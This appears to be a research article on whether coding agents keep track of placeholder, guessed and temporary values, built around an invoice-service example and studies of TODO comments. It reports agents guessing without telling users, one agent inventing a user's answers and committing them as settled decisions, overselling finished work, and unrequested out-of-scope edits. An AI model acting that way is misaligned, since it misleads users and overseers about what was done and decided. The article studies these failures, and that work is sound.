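# Do coding agents track which values are provisional and which are settled?

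## What makes a value provisional, and what tracking it would mean

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work largely on its own. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and tells the user what it did. Two well-known examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Like any programmer, an agent often has to write something before it has everything it needs. It may use a dummy password until the real one is available, pick a number that nobody gave it, or turn off a check that is blocking its work. These provisional values sit in the same files as the settled ones, and if they are still there when the software goes into use, it can overcharge customers or accept payments that never happened. The question is whether agents track which values are provisional, and how anyone could test this.

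A provisional value is a value, function or decision that an agent writes for someone to replace or confirm later. A settled value is one that the agent or its user intends to keep. A value's status is whether it is provisional or settled, and on what grounds. A marker is any written record of that status, such as a comment beginning with TODO.

### The loop, the window and the files

Every coding agent runs on a loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list a folder or run the tests. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the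 full prompt back to the model. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds, and it stops when the model replies with a message instead of a tool request. A turn leaves behind changed files and a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and nothing in the mechanism forces the message to agree with the files.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild the context every time. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows this with Ark, a small research agent. Each call includes the task, the project's instructions, a summary of which files and searches the agent has been through and whether it has run the tests, and the four most recent steps. Ark asks the model for a short "thought" before each action, but its record of a step includes only the tool, its arguments and its output. A thought like "no tax rate given, assume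 20 per cent" would therefore be missing from the next call. Codex, as Bolin shows, instead feeds the model's reasoning back in along with the tool output. How long a thought about a value stays in the context thus depends partly on the harness.

Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) that one call can hold, input and output together. When the prompt nears that limit, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Several current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic, but Osmani's *Long-running Agents* says long jobs fill even those.

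A session is one continuous conversation with an agent. A user can reopen an old session with its history, but a new session starts without any. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison with a project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of what happened before. In a new session, the agent can read what earlier sessions left on disk, which is mostly the code, its comments and its version history. The harness also loads instruction files, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which people write. For long projects, Anthropic has had agents pass structured files from one session to the next.

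Claude Code also keeps its own notes. Anthropic says these should leave out whatever a later session could work out from the code and keep, among other things, decisions that it could not. By this standard, the fact that a number is a guess belongs in the notes, because the code shows only the number. But the model decides each time what is worth saving, and some sessions leave no note. Markers that people write can also be lost. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments out of CLAUDE.md before loading it, so if someone writes "tax rate not confirmed" in such a comment for colleagues, the comment will not reach the model unless it opens the file directly.

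### An invoice service with four loose ends

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a service that issues invoices and takes card payments. The request mentions no tax rate, and the user has not yet opened an account with a payment company. The agent gets the service running anyway. Among several hundred lines of code are these:

```python
TAX_RATE = 0.20
PAYMENT_KEY = "replace-with-real-key"
VERIFY_PAYMENT_NOTICES = False  # for now

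add_customer("Test Customer", "test@example.com")
```

The payment key is a placeholder, a dummy value that has to be replaced with a real one. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University that built more than 15 applications with five agents and similar tools, found one in a journal app. The agent had used a placeholder key without asking for a real one, so the call to the summarising service failed and the user got a canned "Today was a good day…" instead of a summary.

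That canned reply behaved like a stub, a function that returns a fixed response in place of real behaviour. Software tests commonly use stubs and mocks, which are objects that stand in for real components. Even in a test, they can be too simple to be useful. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of how models and agents write them, describes a test in which a mocked function should have returned a series of specific numbers with gaps in it, but the agent supplied a series of ones.

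The test customer is a fixture, fixed data that lets a test run. A fixture can stay in a test suite for years without doing harm, but it needs to be replaced when it stands in for real data, as it does in the service's customer list. The line with the "for now" comment is a temporary workaround. It disables the check that a payment notice comes from the payment company. The agent turned the check off because, with a fake key, it would have rejected every notice.

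The remaining value, the tax rate, is an unmarked guess. It fits the definition awkwardly because the agent may have written it with no plan to revisit it, but it belongs with the others because the request didn't specify a rate and somebody still has to confirm it. Agents seem to guess readily when they can't complete a task directly. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents 200 tasks, from fields such as economics, medicine and law, with broken tools, unclear inputs or missing files. The agents frequently guessed, simulated results or switched to another source without telling the user.

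### The same text, either status

If an agent guesses a tax rate and writes `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, the value is provisional. The agent would have written the same line if the user had asked for 20 per cent, but the value would have been settled from the start. The guessed value also becomes settled if the user reads the line a week later and says the rate is right, even though the code is the same. Whether a value is settled depends on what people intend and what evidence they have, which may exist only in a conversation or in somebody's head. A value can have good evidence behind it and still be temporary, such as a rate that the user has agreed but that will change in April. A guess with no evidence behind it may last for years if nobody looks at it again.

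Running the code does not show whether a value is provisional or settled either. DAPLab describes a shop that takes 10 per cent off any order above $40, where an agent might instead take 10 per cent off each item above $40. A cart with a $50 item and a $20 item would then get $5 off instead of $7, and the code would run without an error.

A marker would help if it were accurate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions by the research organisation Transluce, describes one in which an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers in a file that later agents would treat as locked. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls came back without an answer. After each one, the agent reasoned as if the user had made a specific choice. It then committed the file and presented a list of a dozen "decisions" to the user, who asked where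 the answers had come from. Anyone reading the file later would have found every value labelled as settled, although the user had chosen none of them.

### What "tracking" could mean

The claim that an agent tracks whether a value is provisional or settled can be about what happens inside the model, what the agent writes, or what it does later. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

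Internally, tracking would mean that the model represents a value's status, so that the numbers it computes while processing `TAX_RATE = 0.20` differ depending on whether the user gave the rate or the model made it up. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off those numbers. The line of code has to be the same in both conditions, with only the earlier conversation differing, or the probe may just pick up words like "placeholder". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to alter the internal signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

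An agent can also record that a value is provisional in a stored note, in its message to the user, or in a code comment that says the work is unfinished, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. In some languages, it can leave a hole, a placeholder that the compiler rejects. Testing for these markers requires the full record of a session. An observer lists the values for which the agent had no source and checks whether each is marked. The observer should also count the markers on values that the user had clearly settled, because an agent that wrote TODO beside every value would pass the first check without showing the user which values were provisional.

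Tracking can also show in later conduct, when the agent replaces the value, asks the user to confirm it, or reports it as still open. The natural test is a follow-up task in which the value's status matters, such as preparing the invoice service for launch, in a project that also contains settled values. An agent that questions the agreed invoice number format as readily as the guessed tax rate has not distinguished settled values from provisional ones. The timing of the follow-up matters because the agent may still have the history in its context if the session is the same. In a new session, it depends on a marker or on clues in the value itself, and it may well replace a key that reads "replace-with-real-key" even if no earlier session kept track of it.

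### A later request and a new session

Later in the first session, the user supplies a real payment key and asks for a monthly report of revenue and tax owed. The agent swaps in the key. The payment check could now work again, so there is no longer a reason to keep it off, but no error signals this. The agent has to connect the new key with the earlier line that set the check to `False`. If it doesn't, the service will take real money and also accept forged payment notices.

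The test customer's invoices count towards revenue unless the agent excludes them. The report's tax column multiplies by `TAX_RATE`, so a second feature now depends on the guessed rate. If the agent also writes a test that an invoice for 100 comes to 120, the test will pass because the test and the code use the same guess.

A week later, the user opens a new session and asks the agent to make the service ready for launch. The agent starts from the files. The customer at example.com is recognizable as a placeholder. The words "for now" show that somebody planned to turn the check back on, but not when or why, and it should have been turned back on a week ago. The tax rate looks like one of the better-established numbers in the project because it has no comment, a passing test and two features that depend on it. Reopening the first session would reveal that the rate was an assumption only if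 the agent had said so there and compaction had preserved the statement.

So the tax rate, the riskiest of the four values, also has the fewest signs that it is provisional. A fake key fails the first time anyone uses it, but code with a wrong tax rate can keep running until an accountant checks the rate.

### Losing track and misreporting

Suppose the first agent had finished by reporting that the service was complete and calculated tax correctly. It may have forgotten the guess it made sixty steps earlier, or it may have remembered the guess and left it out. The code and the harm to the user are the same in both cases, but the remedy differs, because a better record helps an agent that has forgotten the guess but does little about one that remembers it and doesn't report it.

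Finished code alone therefore cannot separate the two. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, requires more than failed hidden tests to classify an agent as deceptive. Its judge also examines the tool-call log, file changes and visible test results, and must find evidence there that the agent knew about a failure, incomplete work or a check it never ran, and then claimed the opposite.

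Transluce set a lower bar for what it calls overselling, which does not require intent. An agent oversells if a reasonable user would come away with a false picture when the agent had the accurate one available in its own outputs, logs or reasoning. A language model applying this rubric found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. That figure is a poor guide to how often agents fail to mention a stand-in, because "severe" meant serious consequences or flagrant conduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* also notes that omissions were harder to catch than false statements. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success made up 69.3% of 339 unfaithful claims, but an agent can overstate success whether or not it has lost track of what is provisional.

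One could ask the agent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models, reports that agents which had claimed to be finished would typically admit they had not completed the full instructions as soon as someone asked. This suggests that they already knew, though the question may itself have prompted them to recheck their work, and the essay leaves open whether the understanding was "saliently available" beforehand. A line of reasoning in the log, such as "no rate given, I'll assume 20 per cent", is better evidence that the agent knew a value was provisional, but only at the step where the line appears. Whether the final message was a misreport also depends on whether that line was still in the context when the model wrote the message, which a complete log from the harness could show.

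An agent in a new session may read in an earlier write-up that tax is calculated correctly and repeat the claim in good faith. Redwood Research describes agents that got a key point wrong, seemingly because another AI's output had misled them. An investigator who examined only the new session would find an honest mistake, even if the earlier agent had known that the rate was a guess.

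## The TODO comments that agents write

A comment in the code can reach a new session without the harness's help because it sits beside the value it describes. Researchers can also collect such comments in bulk when the code is public. "Technical debt" is a metaphor from 1992 for the hidden consequences of shortcuts in software. The debt is "self-admitted" when a comment acknowledges the shortcut, and *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) gives "HACK: temporary workaround" as an example.

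Agents are easier to study this way than earlier autocomplete tools. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that agents leave visible traces in a project's history, whereas an accepted autocomplete suggestion looks like the programmer's own typing.

### What agents admit

In *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues (2026) analysed 525 comments in which agents admitted technical debt. The comments come from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, gathered 932,791 pull requests that Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had opened on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset attributes a pull request to an agent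 based on the account that opened it, a label from the agent's platform, or the metadata of its commits (the saved changes it contains).

The five agents are very unevenly represented. The best-documented part of AIDev covers 33,596 pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Codex opened 21,799 of those pull requests and Claude Code opened 459. All of AIDev predates February 2026, so the comments come from older models than the ones people use now.

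Brahmi and colleagues sorted the comments into 34 topics in 10 categories and found mostly requirement debt and design debt. Requirement debt means the code does not yet do everything it should, as with a stub. Design debt covers poor structure and temporary workarounds, such as the payment check in the invoice service that the agent switched off "for now". Agents seem to admit to much the same kinds of debt as developers generally. In the projects that *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) examined, design debt made up 64.8% of the admitted debt and requirement debt 32.0%.

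Brahmi and colleagues also found some differences. The agents' comments had new categories and emphases, covering infrastructure, build pipelines, outside packages and "requirement interpretation driven by developer prompts". The last is the closest match to the guessed tax rate. If the label means what it appears to, agents do sometimes write down that they had to interpret a request. The 525 comments cannot show how often they interpret one without writing it down.

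The agents' comments were slightly more technically detailed than people's, but Brahmi and colleagues found that both often describe a problem without clear guidance on how to resolve it. The next person to open the file may therefore learn that a value is provisional but not what would settle it.

### What makes a TODO comment useful

*What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides a reasonable standard for judging agents' TODO comments. It examines 2,863 TODO comments from 53 popular Java projects, with data ending in December 2022, before coding agents existed in anything like their present form. About 60% of the comments named a task, and the rest drew attention to something without naming one.

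By Wang and colleagues' criteria, a good task comment makes clear what the task is and how to do it, while a good notice describes what is happening and conveys a problem or a possible task. They treated a reason for the work, or a condition that should trigger it, as helpful but optional. By this standard, 47% of the comments were of low quality, including "TODO remove me" and "TODO: do something else with this anyway". Ten experienced engineers who labelled a sample of 50 comments agreed with the researchers about three-quarters of the time, so the standard is somewhat subjective.

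Two comments for the invoice service might read:

```python
# TODO: set to True once PAYMENT_KEY is real (a fake key fails the check)
VERIFY_PAYMENT_NOTICES = False

# TODO: ask the user for the tax rate; the request gave none
TAX_RATE = 0.20
```

The first comment gives a task, a trigger and a reason, while the agent's original had only "for now". An agent that swaps in the real key and searches the project for `PAYMENT_KEY` will find the comment. In the second, the words after the semicolon matter most because they record why the value is provisional. A shorter comment such as "TODO: check the tax rate" also names a task, but a later agent could check the rate against the existing test, find that an invoice for 100 does come to 120, and delete the comment, believing the task was done.

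The programmers in Wang and colleagues' sample often wrote TODO comments to mark provisional code. Among the clear task comments, 20% were requests to remove a workaround and 12% were requests to re-enable commented-out code. Both shares were slightly smaller among the vague comments. So programmers already had this convention before agents took it up, and they used it badly about half the time.

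### Comments that developers write about AI code

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, studied comments much like the agents' own, but written by developers about code in which a language model had played some part. They ran 196 search queries on public Python and JavaScript code from November 2022 to July 2025, looking for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT". After removing duplicates, they had 6,540 comments, of which 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX, the traditional keywords for unfinished work. They read these 96 by hand and excluded ten in which nobody had used AI and five in which the developer admitted no technical debt, leaving 81.

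Of the 81 comments, 33 concerned design, 17 requirements, 17 tests, 11 defects and 3 documentation. Test debt means that someone has put off testing, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Al Mujahid and Imran compare their shares for design (41%) and tests (21%) with those in an older study of self-admitted debt (72% and 2%). They suggest that developers who use AI get a first version quickly and put off completing and checking it, but they call the finding exploratory because the sample is small.

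At least part of the shift could come from how the comments were selected. Developers have little reason to mention Copilot beside a TODO unless its involvement matters to the task, and it most often matters because someone should check the code. A search for comments that name an AI tool would then find a lot of test debt even if AI code went untested no more often than other code.

Al Mujahid and Imran also sorted the comments by the role developers attributed to AI. In 34 comments, the developer was unsure about code that might well have worked. In 22, the developer blamed AI for a fault, and in 19, AI helped reduce existing debt, for instance by supplying tests. The role was unclear in the remaining six.

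The 34 unsure comments are good evidence that a person was tracking which code was provisional. One developer kept a function that Copilot had suggested while admitting, "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). The function became provisional because the developer doubted it, though it may have been correct. The comment doesn't show whether Copilot had marked anything as uncertain.

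It can even be unclear who wrote a comment. One of the study's examples is a disabled function with the description "TODO created by Gemini" and a line that would print "TODO implement me". Al Mujahid and Imran read this as a developer's note that Gemini had generated the function and left it unfinished. The text could just as easily be Gemini's own, which the developer pasted in with the rest of the function. If so, it is one of the few comments in the set that bear on what a model marks as unfinished.

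### Problems that carry no marker

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of the problems AI tools leave in code, whether or not anyone acknowledged them. It covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects, each linked to Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin by an author name, email address, account or co-author line. The researchers checked the files before and after each commit with static analysis, which tests code against fixed rules without running it. They counted a problem as introduced if it was present only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed.

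They found 484,366 problems in only 27,677 of the commits (9.1%), an average of more than 17 per affected commit. The share of commits that introduced any problems ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. This gap may be due as much to how people use the tools as to the tools themselves. Code smells, patterns that make software harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, made up 89.3% of the problems, correctness problems 6.0%, and security problems 4.7%. The most common single problem was code that catches every possible error with a single handler, which can hide failures.

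Almost none of this measures whether a value is provisional. The detectors were Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep, and none of the most frequent rules that Liu and colleagues list is for TODO comments. The line `TAX_RATE = 0.20` breaks no rule that such a tool could reasonably have. Liu and colleagues also excluded tests and configuration files. That is sensible for judging production code, but it removes the files where mocks, fixtures and many placeholder keys usually appear.

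In one of their cases, from Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. The script failed, and about three weeks later a maintainer added the missing line, setting the constant to 3. The commit doesn't show whether Copilot meant to define the constant later or made a mistake. If Copilot had defined it with a guess of 30, the script would have run slowly and the analysis would have found nothing wrong.

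Liu and colleagues also tracked how long problems lasted. Of the 464,900 problems they could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Older problems were about as likely to survive as recent ones, with 22.8% remaining among those more than nine months old and 21.3% among those less than three months old. We would expect this pattern if developers fix problems early or hardly at all, but the age groups also differ in other ways, and the rate was higher, at 28.2%, for problems three to six months old.

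The survival figure is somewhat noisy. Liu and colleagues checked 99 cases by hand and found that their method had classified survival correctly in about 85%. The method also counts a problem as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, so real persistence may be a little higher. There is no human comparison, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace and a supposedly human sample would contain an unknown amount of AI code. Most importantly, the figure covers only problems that off-the-shelf tools can detect. It excludes guessed constants, which may stay longer because no tool flags them.

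### How long the comments last

For TODO comments that people wrote, Wang and colleagues looked for a later commit that removed the same comment from a file of the same name. They then read the change to see whether the developer had done the work or only deleted the comment.

| Quality of the comment | Resolved | Average time to resolve | Removed without the work being done (share of all removals) |
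|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15.7% | 99 days | 5.9% |
| Low | 13.2% | 235 days | 29.2% |
| All | 14.5% | 166 days | 17.5% |

The resolved shares are low estimates because the method loses track of a comment if someone rewords it or renames the file, and because comments from late 2022 had little time to be resolved before the data ended. A comment's quality made only a small difference to whether anyone did the work, but a large difference to how long the work took and whether someone deleted the comment without doing it. Clear comments may describe easier jobs or come from tidier projects, so better wording alone might not bring the same benefit.

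The 14.5% can't be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' result, in which more than three-quarters of the problems disappeared, to show that automatic warnings work better than comments, because the two numbers measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted a problem as gone whenever the offending pattern disappeared, even if somebody had rewritten the function for an unrelated reason. Wang and colleagues required evidence that a developer had dealt with the matter.

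Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures on how often agents' TODO comments are resolved, whether a person or an agent resolves them, and how long it takes. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve earlier studies of debt and AI. The two on self-admitted debt are by Brahmi and colleagues and by Al Mujahid and Imran, who leave what later happens to such debt to future research. There also appears to be no published comparison of how often agents and humans write TODO comments, per line or per pull request. Al Mujahid and Imran's figures cannot provide one because their study started with comments that mention AI.

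The closest evidence covers code in general rather than TODO comments. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set with 6,618 human ones, tracking symbols, which are the names of functions and other things in code. Symbols added by agents disappeared after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. This could mean that agents or their users quickly replace temporary code, but it could equally mean that the code was wrong or that the user changed direction. The measure would also miss the case that matters most here, the correction of a provisional value, because changing `TAX_RATE` from 0.20 to 0.19 leaves the name in place.

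### What a count of comments leaves out

A search for Al Mujahid and Imran's four keywords would find nothing in the invoice service as the agent first wrote it. The fake key is a string inside the code, the test customer and the tax rate have no comment, and "for now" is not one of the keywords. A broader search catches more but also makes more mistakes. The detector in *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* wrongly flagged ten comments about configuration in the Dubbo project, including one about loading a setting whose name ends in "xxx". The same study found comments outside the block of code they referred to, which the researchers had to match up by hand. An agent reading only the relevant lines might never see such a comment.

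Even with better detection, it would be hard to judge an agent by its TODO comments, because a repository contains the markers but no list of the values that needed them. Suppose one agent writes ten placeholders and marks five with TODO comments, while another writes two and marks neither. The first agent looks worse if the comments count as debt and better if they count as honesty. It tracked half of its provisional values and the second tracked none, but it also left five unmarked placeholders in the code, compared with the second agent's two.

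Comparing agents with people would have the same problem. If agents wrote twice as many TODO comments per pull request as people do, they might be leaving more work unfinished or admitting more of it. Giving both the same work would help. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a similar design, in which agents re-implement a project's historical commits so that researchers can compare how debt grows in the two versions. To learn whether agents track which values are provisional, researchers would still have to list the unsourced values in each version.

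A missing TODO comment is the hardest case to interpret. A tax rate with no comment may be the user's own figure, a guess that the agent later lost track of, or a guess that it never registered as one. Project rules can also explain the absence. Wang and colleagues had to drop some projects from their sample because those projects reject code with TODO comments, and an agent that follows such a rule will leave no comment however carefully it tracks provisional values elsewhere. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) does not rely on admissions of debt, on the grounds that debt in projects that use AI also appears in tests, workflows, configuration and documentation. This approach finds more debt but doesn't show whether the agent was keeping track of it.

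A TODO comment is better evidence than no comment, but it shows only that a person or program once described the code as unfinished. That description may have become outdated within an hour, as "for now" did once the real payment key arrived. It may also never have reflected a judgement. Long before coding agents, programming tools inserted lines such as "TODO Auto-generated method stub", which made up 8.7% of the low-quality TODO comments that Wang and colleagues examined closely. A language model trained on millions of TODO comments could plausibly add "TODO: add error handling" because the pattern is common, without assessing whether the code is unfinished.

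If an agent marks a placeholder, then replaces it and deletes the comment before committing, the project's history won't show that it tracked the value well. The committed file can look just as clean when an agent guesses a value and never marks it. Telling the two cases apart requires a session log, of the kind Google has studied, that includes the intermediate edits.

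## What agents do with the TODO comments they read

*Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) examines what agents do after reading a TODO comment that somebody else left. It uses session logs from thousands of Google engineers, with hundreds of millions of agent steps, and covers only comments that name a bug, in a form like `TODO(bug/1234)`. The number identifies a ticket in Google's bug tracker, which records whether the bug is open, fixed or abandoned. For each such comment that an agent read, Saccone and Garikapati could therefore check automatically whether the agent went on to do something about the bug, whether the user had asked for this in the prompt, and whether the bug was still open.

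### How often agents act on a TODO

The figures are easier to follow for a fixed number of sessions. The table starts with 100,000 in which an agent read files.

| What happened | Google's figure | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a TODO or FIXME with a bug number | 13% of file-reading sessions | 13,000 |
| It then took action aimed at that bug | 6% of encounters | 780 |
| The user had not asked for this | 83% of those actions | 647 |
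| The bug was already fixed | 32% of unprompted detours | 207 |
| The bug was obsolete, or nobody intended to fix it | 9% of unprompted detours | 58 |
| The ticket was a duplicate or restricted | 2% of unprompted detours | 13 |
| The bug was still open | 57% of unprompted detours | 369 |
| The bug was open and the agent only looked it up | 61% of open-bug detours | 225 |
| The bug was open and the agent edited code | 39% of open-bug detours | 144 |

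From the second row down, the counts assume one encounter per exposed session. The 13% is a share of sessions, but the 6% is a share of encounters, which Saccone and Garikapati don't define. They also describe the 83% as a share of actions but add "sessions" in brackets. If an exposed session typically contained three of these comments, there would be 39,000 encounters and about 1,940 unprompted actions, some of them in the same session. With one encounter per exposed session, about one file-reading session in 155 included an unprompted action.

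### A finished job that looks open

In one of Google's examples, an agent investigating one bug opened `SurfaceControlTest.java` and spent several steps looking into a TODO for an unrelated bug that had been fixed in 2023. The stale comment made finished work look unfinished. The guessed tax rate in the invoice service had the opposite problem, because nothing marked it as provisional.

An agent can sometimes tell from the adjacent code that a TODO comment is out of date. If `VERIFY_PAYMENT_NOTICES` is already `True`, for example, a TODO to set it to `True` is stale. The code would not help with "TODO: ask the user for the tax rate". If the user confirmed 20 per cent last week and nobody deleted the comment, the line is still `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, so the rate looks provisional even though it is settled. The agent could learn that it is settled only from another record, such as a ticket or an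 old conversation.

Google describes detours to closed bugs as dead ends, and they were for the user, who wanted something else done. But an agent often can't tell that a bug is closed without opening the ticket, so one that opened it, saw "fixed" and went back to work had correctly checked its status. An agent that read the same ticket and then "fixed" the code anyway would have made a much worse mistake. Saccone and Garikapati separate lookups from edits only for open bugs, so their figures don't show how often agents edited code for closed ones.

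The post also doesn't report what share of the TODO comments agents read had closed bugs. If it was about 41%, agents went after closed and open bugs at about the same rate. If it was 70%, they were favouring the open ones, perhaps because stale comments tend to look old. The logs must contain this number, and it would be a more direct test of whether agents track status than anything in the post.

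An agent could correctly recognise that a bug was open and still do the wrong thing. In Google's second example, an agent found a TODO while investigating a bug, ran several searches about it and changed the `ModelDownloaderV1` code without being asked. When the user objected, the agent admitted that it had gone beyond the task. Agents seem prone to this when nobody states the limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) found that removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

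The developers of Zed, a code editor with a built-in assistant, evidently had similar trouble with TODO comments. *Tell the model not to act on TODO type comments* (Lyons) adds a standing instruction for the assistant to ignore such comments unless they are relevant to the task or the user asks. The assistant then has to judge relevance, which is easy for a stray note in a test file but harder for a comment about payment checks when the task is to "make the service ready for launch".

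### The comments that agents pass over

Saccone and Garikapati found that agents passed over the TODO comment in 94% of encounters. They still claim that agents see "a call to action" in text that people skim past, but they give no equivalent figure for people, so the comparison is an impression.

The 94% isn't a success rate either, because it doesn't separate comments that agents judged irrelevant from comments they never considered. The measure also counts only actions aimed at the bug itself. If an agent read "TODO(bug/1234): this rate is a guess" and warned the user about the rate without touching the bug, it would presumably count as having ignored the comment. If an agent launched the invoice service without acting on a TODO about the disabled payment check, Google's count of detours wouldn't increase, although forged payment notices would harm the user far more than a few wasted steps.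 Google measured the effort agents wasted on comments that didn't need attention, but has published nothing on the harm from comments they should have acted on.

### What a detour costs

Sessions with an unprompted detour took 70% more steps, 77% more tokens and 105% more waiting time. These figures come from a regression that controls for the developer, codebase complexity, task type, model tier, number of files read, length of the first prompt and the step at which the comment appeared. It also accounts for the tendency of sessions by the same developer to resemble each other. All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001, as expected with this much data.

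The controls make it unlikely that the gap merely reflects which developers or codebases have detours. They can't rule out that an agent that is already stuck is more likely to start looking up old bugs, in which case it would have lost some of the time anyway. The controls may also understate the time lost to detours, because they hold the number of files read constant and detours involve reading extra files.

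Detours are rare enough that they add little to total token use, though at Google's scale that is still a lot of computing. In the worked example, 647 of the 100,000 sessions use 77% more tokens than ordinary ones. The extra tokens equal about 500 ordinary sessions' worth, or 0.5% of the total.

Untidy code in general also seems to make agents do more work. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in tidiness. The agent did its tasks equally well in both versions, but in the cleaner one it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited about a third less often. The untidy versions had many faults at once, such as dead code, duplicated logic and overlong functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, came from TODO comments.

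### When stale text causes mistakes

Saccone and Garikapati warn that stale text can, in the worst case, lead to incorrect logic, but they don't measure how often it does. The best experiments on this are about instruction files such as CLAUDE.md.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Code fix bugs in 732 runs, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. When the line gave an obsolete test command, agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. They followed an obsolete procedure in 55 of 80 runs, and used an old file location, which the tasks never required, in none of 84. So agents often followed stale text when the task involved what it described. Agents probably read most TODO comments in files they opened for some other reason, which would fit with Google's 94%.

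The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run. But the old test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The shell still reported success because the agents cut the output short with another command. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix tested nothing, though the agents usually recovered within a few steps. Agents followed a stale line in 133 runs and mentioned the mismatch in the final message in only 21 of them. No agent corrected the file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

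Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found more serious damage. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another, for example `print` instead of a logging system. Agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

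Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, but it delivers code, including any TODO comments, as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a file can't take control of the agent. If Xu and Wu are right, the same stale sentence should have much more influence in CLAUDE.md than in a comment, although nobody appears to have tested this. They also found that adding one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This works for conventions, which an agent can infer from the code, but it wouldn't help with the tax rate.

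Text inside the code can mislead models too. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models trained to fix bugs did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, when they also received comments generated from the buggy code. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) placed disabled code containing a known defect near the spot where Copilot or Cursor would write. The tools then produced more defective code. Labelling the disabled code "Vulnerable" made little difference, and telling the tools to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. This suggests that a marker beside a bad value may not be enough, but the models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

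### Google's clean-up agents

Google responded by using agents to find and delete stale TODO comments. The agents started with comments whose bugs were closed. A closed bug wasn't enough to justify deletion, because a comment can still matter after its ticket closes, for instance if someone decides not to fix the bug and the workaround stays in the code. So the agents also checked the history of the bug, the file and the codebase, sometimes going back years, and proposed deleting a comment only when they could confirm that the intent behind it was obsolete. Over six months they removed thousands of comments, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposed changes.

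This is good evidence that agents can work out whether something is provisional when that is their task and the records exist, but weaker evidence that they were right 95% of the time. Deleting a comment can't break a test, so a busy reviewer has little reason to reject the deletion, and the rate leaves out any stale comments the agents missed. The method also needs a ticket to start from, and the comments in the invoice service have no bug numbers, nor do many TODO comments outside Google.

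History also helped in a related task. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to decide which logging statements to remove. When given the relevant history, Claude Code matched developers' actual changes 22.2% of the time, up from 11.1%, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, did so 28.2% of the time, up from 19.6%. Even with the history, both agents' choices usually differed from the developers'.

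### The Copilot experiment and its successors

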